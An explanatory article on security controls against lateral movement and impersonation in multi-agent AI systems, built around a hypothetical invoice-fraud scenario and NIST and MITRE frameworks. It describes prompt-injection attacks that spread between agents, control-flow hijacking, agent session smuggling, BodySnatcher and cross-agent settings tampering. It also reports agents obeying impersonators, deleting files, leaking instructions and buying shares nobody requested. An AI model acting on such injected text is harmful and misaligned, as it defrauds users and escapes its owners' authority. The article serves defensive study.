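# Security controls against lateral movement and impersonation in multi-agent AI systems

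## How AI agents work together, and what lateral movement and impersonation are

Lateral movement and impersonation are long-standing problems in network security. In lateral movement, an attacker who controls one computer or account uses it to reach others. In impersonation, the attacker acts under the identity of a person or service that the target trusts. Both take a new form in multi-agent AI systems, where programs built on language models pass messages, tasks and permissions to one another. An attacker who gains influence over one of these programs can sometimes reach the rest without stealing a password or exploiting a software flaw. Security engineers call a safeguard a control when they state it as a checkable requirement. The safeguards against these attacks come partly from older network practice and partly from research, much of it published in 2026.

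### Agents, orchestrators and two protocols

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) divide the loop into three steps: the agent plans how to make progress on its task, acts through its tools, and observes the outcome. The model does the planning. The software around it, called the harness, turns the model's output into actions, such as opening a file or calling a bank's interface, and returns the outcome to the model as input.

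Two or more agents form a multi-agent system when the output of one can affect another, whether through a message, shared memory, a joint decision or a delegated action. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of such systems, defines them by interaction rather than by the number of models. Two agents that run on the same model count as two participants, while a planner and a checker inside a single agent count as one. The survey calls a participant a "principal", a word security engineers use more widely for any person, agent or service that a system identifies and grants permissions to.

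Many systems have a central orchestrator, which is an agent or an ordinary program that splits a task into parts and hands them to other agents. This usually involves delegation, meaning that the receiving agent acts with some of the sender's authority. Coding tools already start worker agents this way to handle sub-tasks in parallel. Outside coding, the pattern was still rare in mid-2026. The companies that Reid and colleagues consulted each had several agents but had not deliberately connected them across business functions.

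Two open protocols matter most for the connections. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) links an agent to tools and data. The AI company Anthropic introduced it in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). Earlier versions opened a session before sending requests, but in the version of 28 July 2026, each request is self-contained and carries the client's identity and capabilities (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

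The other protocol, Agent2Agent (A2A), links one agent to another. Google published it in April 2025, and version 1.0 followed in March 2026. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) lists the four objects that the protocol standardises. An Agent Card publicly describes an agent's name, skills, network address and the kind of login it requires. A message carries text, files or structured data. A task is a unit of work with an identifier and a state, such as "working" or "completed", and an artifact is whatever the task produced. The calling agent sees only these objects, while the other agent's model, memory, tools and plan stay hidden. This lets two companies do business without opening their systems to each other, but neither can look inside the other's agent for signs of a compromise.

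*Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) gives the example of a restaurant that uses both protocols. The manager's agent uses A2A to ask suppliers' agents for prices and delivery times, and MCP to read the restaurant's own stock list.

### An invoice system

A hypothetical company uses three agents to help pay its suppliers, and one of those suppliers has its own agent. Each agent holds credentials, which are secrets or certificates that a program uses to prove its identity. A credential's scope is the set of actions and resources it permits.

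| Agent | Work | Credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Mail agent | Reads the accounts inbox and writes a summary of each invoice | A token for reading that inbox |
| Orchestrator | Matches invoices with purchase orders, plans the next steps and delegates them | Access to the order ledger and the right to give tasks to the other two agents |
| Payments agent | Keeps suppliers' account numbers up to date and pays invoices | A token for the bank's payment interface and write access to the supplier register |
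| Supplier's agent | Submits invoices and answers questions about them | The supplier's own credentials, and none of the company's |

The company's agents reach the inbox, the ledger and the bank over MCP. The supplier's agent communicates with the orchestrator over A2A. All three company agents can read and write a shared case file on each supplier. Payments above 10,000 euros go out only if the orchestrator and the payments agent both judge the invoice genuine. A clerk watches the log and can stop a payment until the bank executes it.

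Giving the jobs of reading strangers' emails and making payments to separate agents is sensible in principle. However, the content of an email still reaches the payments agent, because the mail agent summarises it for the orchestrator, which turns the summary into a task. The supplier's agent opens another route. Reid and colleagues warn that companies may wrongly treat a system like this as entirely their own, because once a supplier uses an agent for its side of the exchange, the system includes an agent that the company does not govern.

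### The two terms in network security

The non-profit MITRE maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. Its entry on lateral movement covers the techniques that adversaries use to "enter and control remote systems on a network". Some exploit a programming error in a remote service, but an attacker may instead log in with a valid account, present a stolen access token, or hide malicious code in a file on a shared drive and wait for another user to open it. In internal spearphishing, the attacker writes to employees from an account that belongs to the organisation and relies on their trust in it.

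MITRE's *Social Engineering* (2026) describes impersonation as posing as a trusted person or organisation, such as an executive, colleague or vendor, to persuade the target to do something. Email fraud that ends in a payment is one of its main examples, so the invoice system faces a familiar kind of crime. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines a related term, *masquerading*, as an unauthorized entity gaining access to a system, or performing a malicious act, by posing as an authorized one. MITRE's entry is mainly about deceiving people, while NIST's definition also covers deceiving machines. An agent is vulnerable to both because it reads and acts on prose as an employee does and holds an account as a server does.

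### What changes with agents

The change begins with prompt injection, in which someone places text where an agent will read it, intending the agent to follow it as an instruction. The text may be in an email, a web page, a document or the output of a tool. Prompt injection can work because a model receives both instructions and data as tokens (short pieces of text) in one context window and has no built-in way to tell them apart. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a paper on agents in healthcare, calls this weakness structural rather than a fixable bug. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) also treats it as fundamental, and describes methods that mark or separate untrusted text as partial defences. The weakness may prove fixable in future models, but it is prudent for anyone designing a system today to assume that some injected text will get through.

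In a system of agents, injected text can pass from one agent to another. Suppose that an email to the company contains an injected instruction to change a supplier's bank account number. The mail agent includes the change in its summary. The orchestrator reads the summary, finds nothing odd in it and creates a task, and the payments agent updates the register. Every message passes through a channel that the company set up for this purpose, and every credential stays with its rightful holder. Security engineers call the last step the confused deputy problem, in which a party without a permission gets a party that has it to act on its behalf. The problem is much older than language models, but Reid and colleagues consider agents particularly susceptible because developers generally do not train models to question the authority behind a prompt.

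*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) likens this to lateral movement that uses natural language instead of executable code, since an agent with few capabilities can steer one with many if its output becomes part of the other agent's working context. An agent may also write tainted text to a file in one session, and another agent may read it much later, during a scheduled task or after a restart. In the invoice system, the case file could carry tainted text in this way.

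Some of this is familiar from internal spearphishing, which also spreads through words and trust and needs no software flaw once the attacker has the first account. The difference is that an agent may carry out a strange request within seconds, using a bank token it already holds, whereas an employee may telephone a colleague first.

### A false agent, a stolen credential and a hijacked agent

A fraudulent request that reaches the orchestrator in the name of the supplier's agent could have come about in three quite different ways.

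The sender may be a false agent. A stranger sets up an agent, gives it the supplier's name and asks for a new account number. This works only if the company accepts a name as proof of identity. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports a test in which impersonation worked against an agent on the chat platform Discord. In a separate channel, the attacker adopted the display name of the agent's owner, and the agent complied with requests to shut down the system, delete files and reassign administrator access. The paper suggests checking the permanent user ID behind the display name, which would have partially mitigated the problem on Discord.

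A second possibility is that the supplier's agent is real, but a thief has copied its credentials and is using them elsewhere, so both the name and the token are correct. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) explains that such thefts are a particular worry with agents because agents tend to inherit whatever access keys and tokens are in the developer's environment. These are often bearer secrets, which work for whoever holds them. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, the secret strings with which programs log in. If the invoice company ran its three agents on one key, a thief who stole it from the mail agent could also get into the bank account, and the log could not show which agent had made each request.

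In the remaining case, the supplier's real agent, running on its own server with its own credentials, has read injected text and is following it. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (2026) calls an agent hijacked when content it encounters in ordinary operation causes it to act outside its assigned task, even though its permissions allow each individual action. A message from another agent is enough to cause this. Hijacking is not strictly impersonation, because the agent acts under its own name and the attacker never presents a credential.

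This is why an identity check alone does not stop a hijacked agent. The agent is correctly authenticated as itself, and it is authorized to perform the action. Li and colleagues write that the defender's toolkit "checks identity, but not intent". More thorough identification does not help much. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish four things that can count as an agent's identity: the trained model, the configured agent with its instructions and tools, the running process (which they call the workload), and the authority that a person or organisation has delegated to it. They write that the credential for a running process "authenticates the container and not the content". Suppose that the company verified all four for its own mail agent. When the malicious email arrives, it changes only the text in the context window. The model and the approved configuration stay the same, the process runs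 on the same machine, and the delegation is still valid.

The two papers on hijacked agents concern supercomputing centres, where an agent inherits all of its user's permissions. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* describes an agent that is asked to diagnose a failed job in one project, reads a poisoned log, and then opens files in another of the user's projects. The system may record only permitted activity. The gap between what the task requires and what the permissions allow is unusually wide in these centres. Narrower credentials would shrink it. For example, the invoice company's mail agent cannot call the bank, even if an attacker fully controls it. But narrower credentials would not close the gap, because a payments agent must be able to make payments, and an attacker could misuse that permission.

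### Six points at which agents interact

Checking each agent's identity is not enough, so a defender also has to look at what passes between agents. Yang and colleagues identify six points in a multi-agent system's operation where information, authority or control crosses a boundary.

- Admission covers everything that may enter the system, including users, new agents, outside data and messages. The invoice email comes in here, and so does the supplier's agent.
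- Message transfer takes place between parties that are already inside. When the mail agent's summary reaches the orchestrator, it matters whether the summary still shows that the account number came from a stranger's email.
- State propagation occurs when one interaction leaves something in memory that affects a later one. A false note in the case file would do this.
- Authority transfer covers delegation and the use of privileged tools. It is the point at which a piece of text becomes a payment.
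- Collective commitment turns separate judgements into one decision, as when the orchestrator and the payments agent both approve a large invoice. If both rely on the same tainted summary, their agreement is worth little.
- Detection and intervention covers monitoring, blocking, revocation and repair at the other five points. The clerk can act only on what the log shows, and can prevent a loss only before the bank executes the payment.

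An attack does not have to cross all six. In a published attack that Yang and colleagues trace, outside content enters the system and trusted agents relay it to an agent that can write code or send email. Each step may look valid by itself, and the violation becomes clear only when someone follows origin and authority along the whole route.

Attackers also start from different positions. Yang and colleagues distinguish attackers who control content or services outside the system, those who act through an authorized user's interface, those who control one or more agents, and those who control shared infrastructure such as the coordinator or message router. Anyone who knows the company's email address can send a malicious invoice from outside the system.

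### When a failure is truly multi-agent

A system with several agents can fail for reasons other than their interaction. To check whether the interaction caused a failure, Yang and colleagues propose removing the relation between the agents, repeating the attack and comparing the results.

An effect is inherited if it stays much the same when the relation is removed. For example, an injected email that leads the mail agent to misstate an amount would also mislead a mail-reading agent working alone. An effect is amplified if it remains possible without the relation, but interaction changes its likelihood, reach, persistence, privilege or impact. This happens when the misstated amount enters the case file and distorts later payments too. An effect is composition-induced if it disappears without the relation. For example, one fragment of text in an email and another in a message from the supplier's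 agent may each be harmless, and become an instruction only when the orchestrator reads them together.

The test does not work for properties that exist only between agents, such as the independence of the two approvals for a large payment, because removing the relation between the agents would also remove the property being studied. Yang and colleagues call these effects structurally multi-agent. To study them, the experimenter has to keep the relation and vary something about it.

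The choice of baseline also matters. Dividing the invoice system into three agents may well look like an improvement over a single agent with all the credentials, which could read the malicious email and pay immediately. Yang and colleagues note that interaction does not always make a system less secure. Only six of the survey's 21 evaluations of inherited or amplified effects compared the multi-agent system with a single agent. The other 15 show that the attack succeeds under the tested conditions, but not whether a single agent would have failed in the same way.

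## The stages of an attack that spreads from agent to agent

An attack that starts with a malicious email and ends with a stolen payment takes several steps, and a defender may be able to stop it at any of them. Stage models name these steps so that a security team can check whether it has a safeguard for each. MITRE maintains two general models, ATT&CK for computer networks and ATLAS for AI systems. A third, the promptware kill chain, follows a single injected prompt, while Yang and colleagues follow an attacker's influence from one agent to the next.

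### Tactics in ATT&CK and ATLAS

Both MITRE catalogues sort attackers' techniques by tactic, meaning the goal a technique serves, such as getting in, staying in or stealing data. An attacker may skip some tactics and return to others. ATT&CK version 20, released on 13 October 2026, has 15 tactics and 227 techniques for company networks, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Lateral movement is one of these tactics, so ATT&CK treats it as a goal. Impersonation is a way to reach that goal or another, and has been listed as a sub-technique of Social Engineering since version 19, according to Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026).

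Version 2026.07 of ATLAS lists 16 tactics, 14 of which refer to a counterpart in ATT&CK (MITRE, 2026). The other two are AI Model Access, which covers gaining some level of access to a model, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparations such as training a substitute model. MITRE added Lateral Movement only in October 2025. It defines the tactic as gaining access to and control of other systems or components, and names model registries, vector databases and training pipelines as places an attacker may move to. MITRE adds that agents can be valuable targets because they often have more permissions than ordinary user accounts.

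This definition suits an attacker who breaks into a server and takes over the agent running there. It fits the invoice company's malicious email less neatly, because the sender never logs in to anything and only gets text to the payments agent. The techniques MITRE has written for agents fit the email better. Zenity, a security company that worked on them, counts 14 techniques and sub-techniques in the first group. They include Modify AI Agent Configuration and AI Agent Context Poisoning, which has one variant for an agent's memory and another for a single conversation thread. A false note in the supplier's case file would be close to the memory variant.

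MITRE's *Updates* (2025) also introduced a maturity level for each technique. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in a research setting, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise (a simulated attack) or on a realistic system, and "realized" if a real attacker has used it in an incident. The distinction matters for agents because much of the public evidence comes from researchers.

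### The promptware kill chain

Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, argue that prompt injection has grown into a form of malware, which they call promptware. Their co-authors are the security researchers Bruce Schneier and Ben Nassi. A kill chain is an ordered list of the stages of an attack, and the best-known one is the defence company Lockheed Martin's model of network intrusions. The version for promptware has seven stages:

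1. In initial access, the attacker's text enters a model's context window, either typed in by the attacker or hidden in content that the application retrieves.
2. Privilege escalation means jailbreaking, which gets the model to do something that its training or instructions tell it to refuse.
3. During reconnaissance, the injected prompt uses the model to find out which files, tools and agents are within reach.
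4. Persistence keeps the instructions alive beyond a single run of the model.
5. Command and control gives the attacker a channel for sending new instructions.
6. Lateral movement carries the attack to other agents, users, applications or systems.
7. Actions on objective are the harm itself, such as stolen data or an unauthorized transaction.

Two stages work differently than they do in network security. A network attacker usually scouts the target before breaking in, whereas promptware does its reconnaissance afterwards, by querying the model it has reached. In the second stage, privilege escalation, "privilege" means which of its existing abilities the model will use, so an attacker who needs nothing unusual can skip that stage. For example, the payments agent's job includes updating suppliers' account numbers, so a request to change one may not require a jailbreak.

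An attack can achieve persistence in two ways. Instructions planted in an email, document or calendar entry have no effect until the application retrieves that item, while instructions planted in an assistant's long-term memory enter every later conversation. ZombAI, an October 2024 demonstration against ChatGPT, used long-term memory for command and control. A web page planted a memory that told ChatGPT to keep fetching new instructions from a page the attacker controlled.

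Brodt and colleagues divide lateral movement by the boundary it crosses:

- Within one application, a compromised agent can taint the orchestrator's context and so cause another agent to run. The invoice attack takes this route.
- Between applications on one device, the attacker exploits the assistant's permissions. In *Invitation Is All You Need*, a 2025 demonstration against Google Assistant, text in a calendar invitation led the assistant to open the Zoom app and stream video of the user.
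- Between users, an assistant can copy the instructions into messages it sends. The Morris II worm, which researchers built in 2024, spread between email assistants this way.
- Between applications that share data, one can store a tainted item that the other later reads.

When an attack spreads this way, one successful injection can compromise many systems. The seven stages may not fit every attack, and the boundaries between them may not be sharp. Attackers may merge or skip stages, and none of the attacks examined in the paper went through all seven.

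### From the attacker's position to the harm

A kill chain records how far an attack got, but says little about which relationship between agents let it through. Yang and colleagues address this by describing each attack as a route with three parts: the attacker's starting position, the interaction points the attack crosses, and the system-level failure at the end. The previous section covered the positions and the interaction points. The survey groups the failures into seven kinds:

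| Failure | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Containment | The attacker's influence escapes the agent or context where it entered |
| Independence | Agents that should judge separately come to depend on one another or on one source |
| Collective decision | The attacker distorts a vote, consensus or other group decision |
| Goal or trajectory | Interaction diverts the system from its authorized objective |
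| Confidentiality | Protected information reaches an agent or party that should not have it |
| Authorization | Instructions or authority take effect outside their original purpose or scope |
| Availability | An attack on a shared resource degrades service for other agents |

Yang and colleagues then identify eight routes that recur across the literature, which they call attack paths. The paths overlap, and one attack may follow several. Five need only a line each:

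- **Admission and composition:** inputs that are acceptable separately become harmful once the system combines them.
- **Coordination and manipulation:** one or more malicious agents collude, or steer the others towards a false group decision.
- **Peer and state steering:** other agents or stored records pull an agent away from its authorized goal, although direct evidence for this path is thin.
- **Information leakage:** private data passes between agents during the work, even if the final answer looks safe.
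- **Shared-resource interference:** an attacker disrupts something that many agents rely on, a path for which the survey found only one direct study.

The remaining three paths account for most of what this subject calls lateral movement.

**Propagation** begins with an attacker who is outside the system or controls one of its agents. The attacker's text influences one agent, that agent's output influences the next, and each recipient may become a sender. How far the text spreads depends largely on the topology, meaning which agents can communicate directly, and how long it lasts depends on shared state. In the invoice system, the orchestrator sits at the centre, so a filter there would catch tainted messages from the mail agent to the payments agent. But all three agents can read the case file, so the text can bypass the orchestrator. Once the note is in the file, deleting the original email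 would not help either. Yang and colleagues find that researchers have studied recovery much less than spread. Attacks that spread can also have aims other than theft. In CORBA, a study that Yang and colleagues cite, blocking behaviour spread between agents and made the system unavailable.

**Routing manipulation** is an attack on the connections between agents. The attacker controls a participating agent or a shared component, such as the message router, and changes who receives a message, what it contains or which role an agent plays. Several studies in the survey intercept or rewrite messages without compromising the models at either end. Suppose an attacker controls the router between the orchestrator and the payments agent. The orchestrator sends the correct account number, the router replaces it, and the payments agent pays the wrong account. Inspecting either agent would reveal nothing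 wrong. The attacker could also do harm without altering any text, for instance by sending an approval request to an agent known to approve everything. Many of the experiments keep the agents, connections and roles fixed throughout a run, so they give less guidance on systems that add agents or reroute messages while working.

**Delegation** turns an attacker's influence over agents into authority to act. An attacker outside the system, or one who controls a participating agent, gets an instruction into the chain of tasks. Even if each agent has the right to give the next one a task, the last agent may do something that nobody with the necessary authority requested. According to Yang and colleagues, the chain loses the instruction's origin, purpose or scope. The information that reaches the payments agent shows that the task came from the orchestrator, but not that the account number came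 from a stranger, or that the mail agent was only supposed to summarise an invoice. Delegation also makes an attack hard to undo. If an agent has started others and passed on its permissions or memory, cancelling its credentials may leave theirs in place.

### Control-flow hijacking

Control-flow hijacking is the clearest published example of the delegation path. In ordinary software, control flow is the order in which the parts of a program run. In a system with an orchestrator, it is the order in which the agents run. The orchestrator chooses which agent to call next based partly on what other agents report, so an attacker who can influence those reports can influence that order.

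Yang and colleagues trace an attack of this kind, in which trusted agents relay outside content to an agent that can write code or send email. The content may be permissible at admission, since reading outside material is part of the system's work. After message transfer, the resulting task looks reasonable, and the final action is valid if only the agent's immediate sender is considered. If the system also revises its plan and stores the revision, the attack passes through state propagation, and the attacker's influence can outlast the message that carried it.

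The result is an authorization failure, because an outsider's text has ended up directing privileged tools. The invoice attack follows the same route, and setting it out stage by stage shows where the models disagree:

| Step in the invoice attack | Closest ATLAS tactic | Kill-chain stage | Interaction point |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mail agent reads the email | Initial Access | Initial access | Admission |
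| The summary carries the new account number to the orchestrator | Lateral Movement | Lateral movement | Message transfer |
| The number stays in the case file | Persistence | Persistence | State propagation |
| The payments agent changes the register on the orchestrator's instruction | Privilege Escalation | Lateral movement | Authority transfer |
| The company pays the attacker | Impact | Actions on objective | Authority transfer |

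The fourth row is the most likely to cause confusion. In ATLAS, privilege escalation means gaining higher-level permissions, and the attacker does gain the use of permissions that the mail agent lacks. Brodt and colleagues use the term only for jailbreaking, which this attack does not need. A product that "blocks privilege escalation" in their sense could leave the payments agent as exposed as before.

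Real attacks could combine the paths further. Malicious text might enter in harmless-looking fragments, persist in shared memory, sway a group decision and trigger a payment. Yang and colleagues also describe how one kind of failure could lead to the next, but they assembled that chain from separate papers, and no single study has demonstrated all of it.

### Agent session smuggling

Three public cases from 2025 show how misplaced trust occurs in working software. The case most like the invoice company's dealings with its supplier is agent session smuggling, which Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, demonstrated over A2A.

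The researchers built a financial assistant that could see a user's portfolio and buy shares, and a malicious research assistant that ran remotely as a separate agent. When the user asked for a briefing on market news, the financial assistant passed the request to the research assistant. Before answering, the research assistant used the open session to send its own messages. In one test, it asked a series of harmless-looking questions, and the financial assistant gradually disclosed its instructions, its list of tools and the user's earlier conversation. In the other, which assumed that the attacker already knew the available tools, the extra messages led the financial assistant to buy ten shares that the user had not asked for. In both tests, the research assistant then returned the news summary as expected, and a typical chat interface would have shown the user only that summary.

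The financial assistant wrongly assumed that a partner in an ongoing task would send only messages that served the task. Unit 42 had not seen the attack in real use and found no flaw in A2A. Trusting a partner this way would be a weakness in any protocol that keeps track of a conversation. Unit 42 considers the risk lower where a single administrator controls all the agents. For the invoice company, the danger is therefore mainly in the orchestrator's sessions with the supplier's agent, which could use a query about an invoice to ask for much more. Cryptographic proof of the supplier's identity would keep impostors out, but Unit 42 acknowledges that it would not stop a trusted agent that an attacker has subverted.

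### BodySnatcher

BodySnatcher was a flaw in ServiceNow's software, which large organisations use to run internal services such as IT support. The attack began with impersonation. AppOmni, which sells security tools for such platforms, found that an outsider who knew a user's email address could act as that user without a password or second login factor.

Two errors combined to allow this. ServiceNow had added connections that let outside AI agents talk to the agents on its platform, and it accepted one fixed secret, identical for every customer, as proof that the sender was an approved system. Anyone who had the secret could then supply any user's email address, and the platform would treat the sender as that user.

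AppOmni found that impersonation alone let an attacker do no more than send support staff a misleading message under someone else's name, without seeing the reply. But AppOmni could use the same access to run an AI agent that ServiceNow supplied to its customers and that could create records anywhere in the database. In the demonstration, an outsider used the agent to create an account with full administrator rights. The agent asked for confirmation before making changes, but it accepted the answer from the same impersonated user. This is close to what Yang and colleagues call an amplified effect, since the flaw existed without the agent but the agent greatly increased its impact.

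AppOmni reported the problem on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it a week later by replacing the shared credentials and removing the powerful agent. According to the company's advisory, quoted in TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation*, the update went to most of the systems ServiceNow hosts, and customers who run their own received it separately. Security Boulevard's *AppOmni Surfaces BodySnatcher AI Agent Security Flaw Affecting ServiceNow Apps* (2026) reported no known instances of exploitation, and the public vulnerability record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-12420*, also lists exploitation as "none". AppOmni warns that customers may have built the same weaknesses into their own agents and connections, which ServiceNow's update would not fix.

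### Coding agents that change each other's settings

The third case needs neither a message between agents nor a false identity. Programmers often run two coding agents on the same project, for example to have one review the other's work. Each agent reads its settings from files in or near the project folder, and these settings can determine which commands the agent may run without asking and which outside tools it connects to.

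Johann Rehberger's *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, an Embrace The Red post discussed by Willison (2025), demonstrates an attack in which injected text takes over GitHub Copilot and makes it alter the settings of a second agent, Claude Code. When the programmer next starts Claude Code, it loads the altered settings and runs the attacker's code. Claude Code could then change Copilot's settings in return. Some makers had already stopped their agents from changing their own settings without permission, but not from changing the settings of other companies' agents.

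Claude Code wrongly trusted the file because it treated settings in the project as the programmer's choice, although another agent could have written them. Rehberger reported the demonstration to Microsoft, whose security team judged it not severe enough for an immediate fix but said it might look into better protections. Six months later, Kaplan (2026) reported in *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents* that the technique still worked, even as agents became better at protecting themselves. Kaplan had tested it before learning of Rehberger's work, which suggests that the weakness is not hard to find.

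A related problem has since appeared in a system that deliberately gave its agents different privileges. Hyrax (2026) gives a second-hand account of a demonstration by the company Pillar Security involving a widely used Google code repository. Outside contributors could reach the repository's low-privileged automated agents, while only maintainers could reach the high-privileged ones. Pillar showed a way to escalate from the low-privileged agents to the high-privileged ones. The invoice company has a similar division between its mail agent and its payments agent, and its case file is a similar shared place to write.

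### How often lateral movement appears in known attacks

These cases count as demonstrations on MITRE's maturity scale. So does *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week laboratory study in which twenty researchers probed live agents and observed identity spoofing and the spread of unsafe practices between agents. Only a systematic record of incidents would show whether such attacks are becoming more common.

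Brodt and colleagues offer the nearest thing to one. They coded 36 cases from February 2023 to January 2026 by kill-chain stage:

| Period | Cases | Cases with lateral movement | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 12 | 3 | 25% |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 8 | 38% |

The counts match the paper's case-by-case list, but they do not show how often attackers move laterally. The paper calls the cases "prominent", "popular" and "documented", and gives no rule for choosing them. The list mixes incidents with studies, and many entries are demonstrations by researchers, who have good reason to publish attacks that go further than earlier ones. An exception is the theft in November 2024 of about $47,000 from a cryptocurrency wallet controlled by an AI agent called Freysa, but that attack involved no lateral movement. The numbers are also so small that one more case of lateral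 movement among the twelve from 2024 would raise that year's share from 25% to 33%.

Lateral movement in this list also doesn't always mean movement between agents. Three of the eight recent cases are abuses of an assistant's permissions, like the calendar invitation that opened Zoom. The only case in the list labeled "cross-agent" is Prompt Infection, a research demonstration from October 2024. Some recent cases come close, such as AgentHopper, which spread between AI coding assistants through shared code repositories. The rise from three cases to eight is good evidence that researchers have found more ways for an injected prompt to spread, but only weak evidence of how often criminals use them.

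## How security controls for agents are written and audited

The attacks described so far worked because one program trusted another too much. A company might respond with a rule such as "agents must not have more access than they need". Engineers can't implement that rule, and auditors can't check it, until someone decides which agents it covers, what kinds of access it limits, and who judges what an agent needs. Published standards specify some of these details. The US government's main catalogue of controls comes from NIST, and the most detailed list for AI systems specifically comes from OWASP, an open community that publishes guidance on software security.

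### The parts of a NIST control

NIST's catalogue is Special Publication (SP) 800-53. US federal agencies must use it, and many companies adopt it voluntarily. It sorts controls into 20 families, such as access control (AC) and identification and authentication (IA). Each control has an identifier, a statement of what the organisation must do, and a discussion that explains the purpose and gives examples. Many statements contain parameters, which are blanks for the organisation to fill in. Many controls also have enhancements, which add to the basic control and are numbered in brackets after the control's identifier.

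How much a control protects can depend heavily on how the organisation fills in its blanks. Under IA-9, an organisation must uniquely identify and authenticate certain services and applications before they communicate with others, but the organisation chooses which ones. The invoice company could list its own three agents and leave out the supplier's agent because someone else runs it. The company would then satisfy the control on paper while accepting messages from anyone who used the supplier's name.

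The main statement of AC-6, on least privilege, has no blanks. It allows users, and processes acting for them, only the access they need for their assigned tasks. The enhancement AC-6(7) has two blanks, for how often the organisation reviews privileges and whose privileges it reviews. The invoice company might write "every 30 days" and "all agents and the staff who administer them". Without such a review, a permission granted for one urgent job could stay in place for years.

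Organisations rarely choose controls one by one. A companion publication, SP 800-53B, provides ready-made baselines for systems where a security failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. AC-6 is in the moderate baseline, but IA-9 is in none of the three. A company that adopted only the moderate baseline would therefore lack the control that deals most directly with a false agent.

### How an overlay adapts a control

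An overlay is a set of controls selected and adapted for one kind of system. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, an overlay's developers can pick controls from the catalogue, modify them, add guidance and set parameter values. NIST (2026) showed what an overlay for AI might look like in an annotated outline issued for a workshop in January. The outline covers predictive AI and uses two examples, a system that forecasts equipment failures and one that screens job applicants. It assumes that the organisation already has the moderate baseline in place.

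To develop the overlay, NIST starts from its own taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, maps those attacks to controls, notes which controls the organisation should already have, and tailors the selection to the use case. The entry for least privilege, which the outline numbers AC-06, has these fields:

| Field | Entry for AC-06 |
|---|---|
| In the moderate baseline? | Yes |
| Phase of the AI life cycle | Continuous |
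| Assumption | Access control for the AI system may be part of the organisation-wide system for managing identities and access |
| Tailoring | New discussion text |
| Related attacks | NISTAML.011 and NISTAML.013, both of them forms of poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts a model or its training data |

The new discussion extends least privilege to "non-human identities", including AI agents. The organisation identifies the minimum access rights that users, services, models and pipelines need to do their work. It also considers giving separate identities to training pipelines, inference services (the programs that run the model) and monitoring agents. NIST adds that the permissions people and agents need will change over the life of the system.

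Separate identities would rule out shared API keys. However, the overlay's text only says to "consider" them, and it appears in the control's discussion, leaving the control statement unchanged. A company that considered separate identities and rejected them as too much work could still argue that it had followed the overlay.

The rest of the outline follows the same pattern. NIST drafted entries for 11 controls and enhancements, each with new discussion text, but none changes the wording of the requirement. Only one, RA-05 on vulnerability scanning, has a suggested parameter. NIST proposes scanning at deployment, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at "organization-defined intervals based on risk assessment", so the organisation still has to choose the interval.

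The overlay does add obligations in another way, because six of the 11 are enhancements outside the moderate baseline. One of these, SA-15(01), covers quality metrics, and under it NIST expects organisations to hold back any model that misses the targets they set for it.

Some of this guidance would be hard to apply to agents. For SI-03(08), on detecting unauthorized commands, NIST suggests checking incoming data for system-level commands, as software already does for SQL injection, an attack that hides database commands in ordinary input fields. A program can recognise SQL by its fixed syntax, but a malicious instruction to an agent can be an ordinary sentence, such as "Please use our new account number", that honest suppliers also write.

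The outline also includes no control from the identification and authentication family, in either its 11 entries or its long list of further candidates. That omission may be reasonable for predictive AI in an organisation that already has the baseline. An overlay for multi-agent systems would need controls from this family, and IA-9 is an obvious candidate.

### Where the multi-agent overlay stands

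NIST (2025) announced the project on 14 August 2025 with a concept paper that proposed five use cases: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, multi-agent systems and AI developers. NIST describes a multi-agent system as several agents working "in concert" towards complex goals with limited human supervision, with the abilities of a single agent plus coordination. DHInsights, a health technology publication, summarised the multi-agent use case as early in adoption but likely to grow.

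The invoice system fits this description imperfectly. NIST's short text refers to cooperating agents and does not distinguish those under one owner from those that belong to different companies. The supplier's agent cooperates only partly with the orchestrator, since the two companies may disagree about what an invoice should say.

The January outline divides the series into five reports. IR 8605 will explain the method, and the other four will contain the overlays. The agent report, IR 8605D, covers both single-agent and multi-agent systems and comes last in the planned order. NIST intends to finalise the series in 2027, "pending available resources".

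NIST's overlays are behind their original schedule. ThreatDown's *How NIST is going to secure AI* reported a plan to release drafts in early 2026. In January, NIST had an outline of one overlay and aimed to publish drafts of the first two reports by the third fiscal quarter, which ended in June. The project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, last updated on 20 October 2026, still offers only the concept paper and the predictive AI outline, with no draft for single or multiple agents.

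The title of that page reflects the project's new name. On 20 October, NIST renamed it from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). An executive order of 29 September requires federal departments to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The five use cases have not changed. Older documents keep their original wording, so anyone searching for the project's documents needs both names.

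For now, nobody can audit the invoice company against a NIST overlay for multi-agent systems. The company can still choose controls directly from SP 800-53 and use the AC-06 entry as a pattern for adapting them.

### Examine, interview and test

Another companion publication, SP 800-53A, explains how to check each control. It breaks the control into statements that are either true or false of the organisation. To decide whether a statement is true, assessors can examine documents, settings and records, interview the people responsible, or test a mechanism by using it and comparing the outcome with the expected result. They then record each statement as "satisfied" or "other than satisfied".

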